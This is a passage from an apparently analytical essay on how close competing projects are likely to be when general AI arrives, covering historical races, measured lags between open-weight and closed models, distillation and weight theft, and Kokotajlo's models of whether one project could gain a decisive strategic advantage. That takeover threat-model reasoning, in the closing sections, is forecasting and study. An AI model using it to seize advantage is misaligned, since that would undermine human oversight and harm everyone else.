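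A year later, Simonton used data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations: genius, chance, and the zeitgeist, meaning that the time was ripe. Chance did best and the zeitgeist came second. These two explanations are compatible because the model takes *m* as given, and how ripe the time is affects *m* by changing how many people try and how likely each is to succeed.

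Merton also wrote that the record usually shows who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. He therefore considered discovery "inevitable" only under conditions that nobody had identified very well. He thought it could become "anything but inevitable" if funders supported only one or two groups to avoid duplication.

### The gap between first and second

The Poisson model gives the number of makers but not when each one succeeds. A simple example with invented numbers shows why timing is a separate problem. In it, five projects work independently on general AI, and each would take five years on average. Each project's time to success is exponentially distributed, meaning that its chance of succeeding in the next month is the same however long it has been trying.

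Each project succeeds at a rate of one-fifth per year, so the five together have a rate of one per year, and the first success comes after one year on average. The remaining four have a combined rate of four-fifths per year, so the second success comes 1.25 years later on average, which is longer than the wait for the first. The chance that the second success comes within six months of the first is only about one in three.

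Adding competitors doesn't produce a tie, because it shortens the gap between the first and second success only by making the first come sooner. If *n* projects each take *T* years on average, the first succeeds after an average of *T*/*n* years and the second *T*/(*n* − 1) years later. With 20 projects and a five-year average, both figures are about three months. If the average wait for the first success is a year, the average gap is more than a year, however many projects there are.

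Projects that depend on a shared input tend to finish closer together. Suppose all five projects are waiting for the same thing, such as a better chip or a published method, which arrives after about five years. Each project then needs another six months on average to finish. The first finishes about five weeks after the shared input arrives, and the second six or seven weeks after that.

A near tie can also happen without sharing if the work consists of many small steps. The first version of the race assumed that a project is no closer to success after four years than on its first day, which suits a search for a single lucky insight. Suppose instead that each project has to complete 25 steps in a row, each taking a fifth of a year on average. The total still averages five years, but good and bad luck partly cancel out across the steps. The first project finishes after nearly four years and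 the second about seven months later. So if Hanson is right that progress consists of many small insights, equally capable projects should finish closer together than if Yudkowsky is right about a few deep ones. But equal capability is a large assumption, since a project that completed every step 20% faster would save about ten months.

History gives some support to the idea that sharing matters. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and scientists' citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The topics the two sides worked on became less alike each year, and they did not keep making the same discoveries in parallel. Something similar happened in mathematics during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had done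 a lot of work on problems of that kind. AI companies are much less isolated from one another, which may help explain why they often release similar systems within months of each other.

### Races between states

Governments have sometimes competed directly for technologies they expected to matter strategically. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a table of such races, listing when different countries acquired nuclear weapons, missiles and the ability to launch spacecraft. According to Katja Grace's summary, Bostrom drew on past races for his view that rivals are usually months or years apart. Four of the races in his table are below, with the months added to show the gaps.

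| Achievement | First | Second | Gap | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months | UK, 1952 |
| Hydrogen bomb | US, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months | UK, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | 3 weeks | China, 2003 |

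The table also includes missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, for which the Soviet Union was about five years behind the United States.

Two of the shortest gaps depend on what counts as the same achievement. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion and was not the two-stage type that the United States had tested. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States. Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight in May 1961 did not reach orbit, unlike Yuri Gagarin's. John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth, ten months after Gagarin.

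The third country was usually years behind, and in human spaceflight the gap was 42 years. A race can therefore end with two competitors that spend enormous sums finishing close together and everyone else far behind. In AI, that would still be a multipolar result, but with far fewer winners than the number of companies trying might suggest.

These races are a small sample, and Bostrom chose them because they were strategically important. The competitors also weren't independent. Soviet spies had obtained details of the American atomic bomb, so the Soviet Union had help in building its own four years later.

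### The first general-purpose computer

There was little argument about who had tested the first atomic bomb. But historians still disagree about who built the first general-purpose computer, a machine that can do different kinds of calculation when given different instructions. Their answers depend on which features they require.

| Machine | Working by | Electronic | How users changed its task |
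|---|---|---|---|
| Z3, Berlin | May 1941 | No | Instructions on punched film |
| Atanasoff–Berry Computer, Iowa | 1942 | Yes | They couldn't |
| Colossus, England | Early 1944 | Yes | Switches and plugs, within codebreaking |
| ENIAC, Pennsylvania | Late 1945 | Yes | Switches and cables |
| Manchester Baby, England | June 1948 | Yes | A program in the machine's own memory |

For nearly three decades, ENIAC was usually considered the first electronic computer. John Mauchly and Presper Eckert built it at the University of Pennsylvania for the US Army, to calculate the paths of artillery shells. The university presented it to the press in February 1946, and it became famous at once.

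Colossus was already two years old when ENIAC was unveiled in 1946, but it was secret. Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer, had designed it for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who used it against messages between German army commanders. Ten of the machines were working by the end of the war. The British government then dismantled most of them, and Flowers burned his drawings on orders. The government began releasing photographs and short descriptions in 1975 and published a detailed wartime report only in 2000. Before the 1975 releases, historians of computing credited ENIAC as the first large programmable electronic machine because they had no way of knowing about Colossus.

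Colossus played no part in a court ruling about who had come first, because it was still secret. Sperry Rand owned the ENIAC patent and wanted royalties from other computer makers, including Honeywell, which challenged the patent. In October 1973 Judge Earl Larson ruled it invalid, partly because he concluded that Mauchly and Eckert had taken the basic idea of an automatic electronic digital computer from John Atanasoff. Mauchly had visited Atanasoff in Iowa in 1941 and studied the machine that Atanasoff was building with his student Clifford Berry. Larson also found that people had been using ENIAC for more than a year before its inventors applied for the patent.

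The ruling changed which machine counted as the first computer by changing the definition. The Atanasoff–Berry Computer was electronic and digital, which is what mattered for the patent, but it was not general-purpose and could only solve systems of up to 29 linear equations. Later, when practically every computer kept its program in memory, some historians made that a requirement too. By their definition, neither ENIAC in its original form nor Atanasoff's machine qualifies, and the first computer is the Manchester Baby, which ran its first program on 21 June 1948.

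The Z3 is the strangest case, because nobody knew how general it was. The engineer Konrad Zuse built it from about 2,000 telephone relays and showed it to a group of scientists in Berlin in May 1941. It followed instructions punched into a strip of film, but it had no instruction for choosing its next step based on an earlier result. People therefore assumed that it was not a universal computer, which can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Alan Turing had defined such a machine in 1936. An air raid destroyed the Z3 in 1943.

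In 1998, 55 years after the Z3 was destroyed, the computer scientist Raúl Rojas showed that it had been universal in principle. Joining the ends of the film would make the machine repeat its instructions indefinitely, and arithmetic could take the place of choices. To choose between two numbers *a* and *b*, the machine could compute *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*, where *t* is 1 if some condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. It would do the work for both possibilities and multiply the unwanted result by zero. By Turing's standard, this made the Z3 the first working universal computer, although the method would have been hopelessly slow and no one ever used the machine that way.

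### Where the comparison breaks down

Each of these things could happen with general AI. A company could keep a system secret, people could change the definition after several systems existed, or someone could discover that an old model had been more capable than anyone realised. But Rojas could settle the question about the Z3 because universality has an exact mathematical definition and he could check the machine's design against it. No accepted definition of general AI allows such a proof. A future researcher who still had an old model's parameters could run it again, which Rojas could not do with the original Z3, but the result would depend on the tests the researcher chose and the tools the model could use.

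The Z3 could also be universal and still be of little use for most tasks. General AI, by most definitions, has to do a wide range of tasks well, so its users would probably notice that it was unusually capable, even if they disagreed about what to call it.

A secret as long-lasting as Colossus also seems less likely. Colossus belonged to a government that could order its staff to keep quiet for decades and didn't need to sell what the machine did. AI companies need customers, and their researchers often move to competitors. A company could more plausibly keep a system secret for a few months. Even that could matter, because an AI that could do the research needed to build a better one might give its owner a growing advantage before anyone else knew it existed. None of the machines of the 1940s could do this, so Britain's early lead in electronic computing didn't grow by itself.

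## How close are the leading projects, and how do capabilities spread?

Researchers have measured how long developers take to match one another's released models, but nobody can yet measure how far apart in time different projects will reach general AI. Most of these researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through a hosted service. They usually find that the best open-weight model is three to seven months behind, though estimates range from less than two months to ten, depending on the method. The three leading American companies have been much closer to one another, sometimes only weeks apart.

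### How scores become months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, bases its estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the statistics. Each model has a capability *c*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

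1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵃ⁽ᶜ⁻ᵈ⁾).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. If the benchmark's slope is steep, a small difference in capability makes a large difference to the score. Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. On its capability scale, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scores 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

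To convert a gap in points into months, researchers look for the date when the frontier was at the follower's present level. The time since that date is the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which no one can measure until the follower gets there.

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the best scores of closed and open-weight models since January 2023 and found that open-weight models were about three and a half months behind on average. The 90% confidence interval was wide, running from 1.1 months to 5.3. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, therefore counted as matching GPT-4, which scored 126, about 14 months later. The gap varied a lot. It closed completely for a while in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama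 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model.

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight model lagged the best closed model by an average of four months, or 8 points. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. It repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and recalculated the scores, counting the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This standard is lenient, since a model can meet it and still probably be weaker. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

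The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because Epoch AI changed its method and the range around its earlier estimate already included four months.

### Why private tests show a larger gap

The measured gap depends more on the kind of test than on the averaging. A 2026 comparison on 17 benchmarks found open-weight models 4–6 months behind closed ones on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8–10 months behind on the eight with private questions. For each benchmark, the researchers set target scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first reaching each target and an open-weight model doing so. This gave them about 110 usable measurements.

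Developers can train models on public tests, sometimes by accident when the questions and answers end up in data collected from the internet. They can also deliberately train them on very similar tasks. Either way, the score rises more than the general ability it is supposed to measure. If developers of open-weight models do this more than their competitors, public tests will understate the gap between them. Epoch AI gives this reason for thinking its four-month figure may be too low.

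But the private tests may exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where faulty software can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath, a private set of very hard mathematics problems. The private tests also covered a different mix of skills, and all the tests of pure reasoning were private, so training to the test may not explain the whole difference.

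Lags vary between fields too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla supports open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's average.

For cybersecurity, Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write software that exploits a security flaw. In October 2026, the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), while the best closed models had reached 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

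Other testers found similar lags:

- Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and found it four months behind on narrow tasks and seven on longer simulated attacks. Its tests of earlier open-weight models had shown gaps of six to ten months.
- Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months on tasks measured by how long people take to do them, as The Decoder reported.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, without converting the difference into months.

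Anthropic researchers found a slightly shorter gap by tracking one ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model that could do this, Claude Mythos Preview, about five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI's index also puts GLM-5.3 only five points below Mythos Preview.

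*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest general figure, dated 3 December 2026. It uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows between releases, so studies that measure only on release days will find smaller gaps than Epoch AI's daily average does.

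### The leading American companies

Epoch AI's May 2026 data also show how close the developers of closed models were to one another. The table lists each company's first model in the data to score at least 155, plus Moonshot's Kimi K3, for which scaling01 calculated a preliminary score.

| Company | Model | Date | ECI | Days after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | 0 |
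| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | 62 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 155.5 | 161 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, and the companies' order and the gaps between them depend on the threshold. Google was the first to reach 153, in November 2025. OpenAI reached it 23 days after Google, and Anthropic 79 days after Google. All three reached 155 within two weeks of one another, with Anthropic joint first.

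The rankings of the leading models changed quickly in late 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169 on the index and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, up from 157 for Google's best model in early September. Anthropic moved five points ahead on 9 November with Fable 5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes these models as the top two on the index.

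Which company is ahead also depends on the kind of work being tested. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test covering eleven fields, from chip design to law, but found it poor at software engineering. If general AI arrived while the companies were this close, the choice of tests could decide which of them counted as first.

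### China and the case of Kimi K3

Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones on Epoch AI's index since 2023, according to gmays's post *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*. The average lag for open-weight models is shorter, partly because Meta, an American company, used to make the leading ones.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, seemed to have nearly closed the gap. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own mixture of tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

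scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the main Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Raschka's figure, from a different Artificial Analysis index, is 95 days. Across four sets of tests, the estimates for K3 range from slightly ahead to five months behind.

The ECI is probably the better guide to K3's general ability, because tests of agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 did best at programming. On FrontierMath it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Moonshot's own list of tests included none on cybersecurity or very long documents, and little serious mathematics.

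Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts his estimate with K3's release ten weeks later, as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But K3's published results gave no evidence about cyber capabilities, and Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is at the lower end of Amodei's range.

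The gap was larger when measured forward. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview would have scored about 161 in April 2026. If Chinese models kept improving at the same rate, they would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months later. Moonshot's models were improving faster, and if that trend held, they would reach it in late December 2026, after 8.6 months. When the leader makes a large jump, competitors can be five months behind by the backward measure and still need twice as long to catch up.

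### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The company published the model's test scores but hid most of its working and gave few details of the training. Other companies had their own reasoning models within months.

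| Company | First reasoning model | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

These dates give the time to a first attempt, and an equally good model sometimes took longer. DeepSeek's first version was a preview in its chat service, and the full R1 followed on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. The full R1 matched o1-preview on the index Raschka used but scored 12 points lower on Cloutier and colleagues' tests. No open-weight model closed that gap until an updated R1 came out in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. By then OpenAI had released a better model, o3.

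The followers also had their own work to build on. Cloutier and colleagues point out that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. Competitors learned from OpenAI's success that it was worth far more effort, and DeepSeek then published its method and R1's weights, which made the technique available to everyone else.

### Two gold medals in one week

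The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, contestants had two four-and-a-half-hour sessions to solve six problems worth seven points each. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six under the same time limits, scoring 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. On 21 July, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had also scored 35. Both systems read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and both failed on the sixth problem.

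The results differed in how well others could check them. The olympiad's own markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its model's proofs.

The contest's yearly schedule explains much of this apparent tie to within two days. Any two companies that became good enough between one July and the next would succeed in the same week. In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems scored 28, one point below gold, after people translated the problems into a formal language and with up to three days of computing on a single problem. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have reached gold level months apart during the following year, and the olympiad wouldn't have shown it. A yearly test for general AI could hide the same kind of gap.

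The ability spread to an open-weight model in a little over four months. In late November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which achieved a gold-level score on the same problems. Solutions were public by then, so the result is weaker evidence than a score in the contest itself.

### How capabilities spread

The knowledge that something can be done is the easiest thing to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister was the first to run a mile in under four minutes, in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. A company that knows a method exists can put many people to work on it without fearing a dead end. Even a few published details help a great deal. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

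Full publication saves competitors much more work. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The leading companies now publish less about their best methods, but their researchers still talk and change jobs. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes Silicon Valley researchers going home and discussing the latest technical secrets with friends at other companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. A researcher who moves cannot legally take files, but can remember which experiments failed, and that may save a new employer months of work.

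Open weights give competitors the finished model, which they can study, run or continue training for their own purposes. Lambert thinks Chinese companies especially benefit because they openly build on one another's models, so a good technique can quickly become standard among them.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another:

1. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions or tasks.
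2. It saves the answers, including the working if the model shows it.
3. It filters out bad answers and trains its own model to produce the good ones.

DeepSeek distilled R1 by using it to train smaller Qwen models from Alibaba. The results, reported by Epoch AI, show how well distillation works and where it stops working. The columns show the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

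| Model | Parameters in use at once | Hard contest mathematics (AIME) | Easier contest mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability at the easier mathematics but scored less than half as high as R1 in science, which requires broader knowledge. A distilled model can therefore nearly match its teacher on a narrow test and still be much worse in general.

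Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, were enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. Nobody outside those companies knows how much any such training helped them. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as more training consists of models attempting tasks and learning from their own mistakes, because another model's answers can't fully replace that practice.

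Theft would be the fastest way to catch up. A model's weights are a very large file, and a thief who copied it would have the finished model without paying to train it. When Meta shared its first Llama model with selected researchers in February 2023, somebody leaked the weights online within about a week. A thief who obtained only the weights would still need chips to run the model, and would lack the data and methods for building its successor. Other secrets can be worth stealing too. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he worked with companies in China.

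### What slows it down

Companies behind the leaders are held back mostly by a lack of computing power. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company that knows a rival's method still has to test it and then train a new model, and a training run might take three months. Most of the leading companies' computing power goes into experiments. Some inventions, including the transformer, also benefit companies more if they can train larger models. Rich companies can also copy poorer ones, particularly those that publish their models' weights.

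A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much Chinese developers gain from copying and their own better methods. Tom Davidson expected effective compute, which includes better algorithms, to grow at least fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, a company with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would be about 17 months behind (log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years), and a company five months behind would have about half the leader's effective compute. If Chinese developers have a tenth of the computing power and are only five months behind, they must be making up a factor of about five through copying and better methods. This roughly agrees with Epoch AI's guess that distillation can narrow a tenfold disadvantage "several times" but not remove it. Both figures are very uncertain, and total spending is only a crude guide to what goes into any one model.

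Export controls are meant to preserve this disadvantage. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent computers abroad, and China may eventually make enough good chips of its own. Epoch AI expects the controls to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years but is less certain about the period after that.

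Private data and secrecy slow followers in ways that are harder to measure. The leading companies have many more paying customers, and records of those customers' work show where the models fail. Competitors can't easily collect such records from public sources. A company can also make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, or by keeping its best model from the public. If the best model is unreleased, outsiders can't measure how far ahead the company is.

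Lambert expected all this to produce a wider gap than it has. He suggests that diminishing returns to computing power may be the reason. If each equal step in performance takes several times as much computing power as the last, a company with ten times the resources gets only a little further ahead.

### Cycles or a steady gap

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A leading company develops a new kind of model and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did, copy it and catch up. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. For each period, they chose tests suited to its models and measured how long open-weight models took to match its first closed model.

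Open-weight models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI offered it to developers. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the period of agents. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the lag halves with each period. But the trend has only three points, and the last depends on their choice of Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 came out soon afterward and scored higher on their tests. Open-weight models took six months to match it, so the lag no longer halves if GPT-5.2 is used instead.

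Lambert thinks the gap has stayed at about six months and that the excitement around each new open-weight model is overblown. A forecast by Jamie Dborin of the software company Doubleword provides an unusually clear test of whether the gap is shrinking. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), written in June, extended the recent trend on the main Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't believe this result, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the gap was 93 days.

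Whether open-weight models are catching up depends on which tests are used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that on the main Artificial Analysis index, the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and had shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. The comparison on 17 benchmarks found almost the reverse, with the gap smallest in January 2025 and wider since. The claim that open-weight models are steadily catching up is therefore weaker than a single chart can make it look.

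The average gap can also stay steady while the gap itself rises and falls. Suppose a leader makes one large jump each year and its competitor copies it after six months. The competitor's lag grows by a day each day, from zero to six months, then drops back to zero for the rest of the year. The lag averages only a month and a half, even though the leader has something no one else can match for half of every year.

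If general AI depends on a new kind of method, the time needed to copy that method matters more than the average lag. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models, its closest American competitors took three to five and a half months to produce their first versions. If general AI instead comes from gradual improvements to methods that all the leading companies already have, the gaps of two to eleven weeks between those companies in the winter of 2025–26 are a better guide.

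## Does a lead grow or shrink when AI speeds up AI research?

The gaps between projects were short in 2025 and 2026, when people still did most of the research. AI now does a growing share of it, which could widen or narrow those gaps. The leading project has the best AI and can use it to make further improvements. Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected this process, called recursive self-improvement, to produce a single winner. But if the followers speed up too, they will need less time to reach the leader's current level.

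### A winner without a sudden jump

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could come to dominate even if AI improved gradually. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects learning from one another. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to take over the world.

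Kokotajlo's evidence came from military history. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should give as much advantage as a 30-year lead did then, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a 0.3-year lead should be enough. Kokotajlo is not a historian, and these comparisons are guesses.

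Kokotajlo used a toy model to answer the objection, familiar from Hanson, that the leader would have to out-innovate everyone else combined:

1. Projects discover ideas, and each project either publishes an idea or keeps it private.
2. A project can use its own private ideas and everyone's public ones.
3. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas. Project A has 100 private ideas, and three competitors have 60 each. The competitors have 180 private ideas in total, but none can use the others', so A works with 1,100 ideas and each competitor with 1,060. A therefore finds new ideas slightly faster than any competitor, and its advantage grows.

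Private ideas escape through leaks, spying and sales. Kokotajlo expected AI to speed these up much less than research, because people and companies would be much the same as before. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a company can keep secrets more easily than a whole economy can. He also thought investors could support a secretive project for about five years. Rivals might pool their research to compete with the leader, but he expected such a coalition to be hard to organise, and a successful one would be another project that could dominate.

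In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and a one-year lead narrows to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. His own multiplier gives only 5 to 50 years, so much of the range falls short of the 30 years he thought sufficient.

### Ideas and years

In early 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in private ideas with a lead measured in time.

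In an example with invented numbers, the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks. If the follower finds 100 ideas a year, it needs three years to catch up. If AI raises that pace to 1,000 a year, it needs 0.3 years, or less than four months. The lead is still 300 ideas, but it has shrunk by nine-tenths when measured in time.

Kokotajlo compares projects that keep all their ideas private to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them grows a little, while the gap in time shrinks a lot. He concludes that holding a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning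 a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

A shorter lead isn't necessarily a weaker one, though. One reader asked whether the ability to take over the world would depend on a project's lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. If dominating took a 30-year lead when projects found 100 ideas a year, it took 3,000 private ideas. A project with 300 has a tenth of what it needs, both before and after research speeds up, and has to find the rest to dominate.

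Faster research tends to bring arrival dates closer together without necessarily making dominance less likely. Several projects might reach general AI within weeks of one another, but the first could still be as far ahead in ability as a one-year lead would have put it at the old pace.

### How much faster the leader has to be

The same model gives a condition for keeping a lead. Let *T* be the lead in years, measured as the number of ideas the follower lacks divided by the number it finds per year. The follower's pace grows at rate *g*, and the leader finds ideas faster than the follower by a fraction *m*. The lead then changes at the rate

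d*T*/d*t* = *m* − *gT*.

The lead holds steady only if *m* equals *gT*. If *g* = 1, the follower's pace multiplies by about 2.7 each year, and a lead of 0.3 years holds steady only if the leader is 30% faster. The table gives the margin for other cases.

| Follower's pace doubles every | To hold a 3-month lead | To hold a 6-month lead | To hold a 1-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 9% | 17% | 35% |
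| Year | 17% | 35% | 69% |
| Six months | 35% | 69% | 139% |
| Three months | 69% | 139% | 277% |

Two identical cars satisfy the condition automatically, because the one in front is further into its acceleration. Public research can change this, because both projects gain from it. Suppose the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 of them public and 100 its own, and the leader gains the same 900 but finds 130 of its own. The leader makes 30% more discoveries but gains only 3% more ideas overall. With *g* = 1, its lead grows from 300 ideas to about 350 over the next year, but the lead in time shrinks from 16 weeks to less than seven. To stay 16 weeks ahead, the leader would have to start out finding 400 ideas of its own a year, four times as many as the follower. If half the follower's ideas were its own, the leader would need to find only 60% more of its own than the follower does.

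Kokotajlo thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably achieve a decisive strategic advantage. He gives no calculation for the 30% figure.

Public research has done a good deal to make training more efficient so far. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, public knowledge alone made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, nearly doubling its efficiency each year. The models were tiny by current standards, and the experiment leaves out whatever AI companies discovered and kept to themselves.

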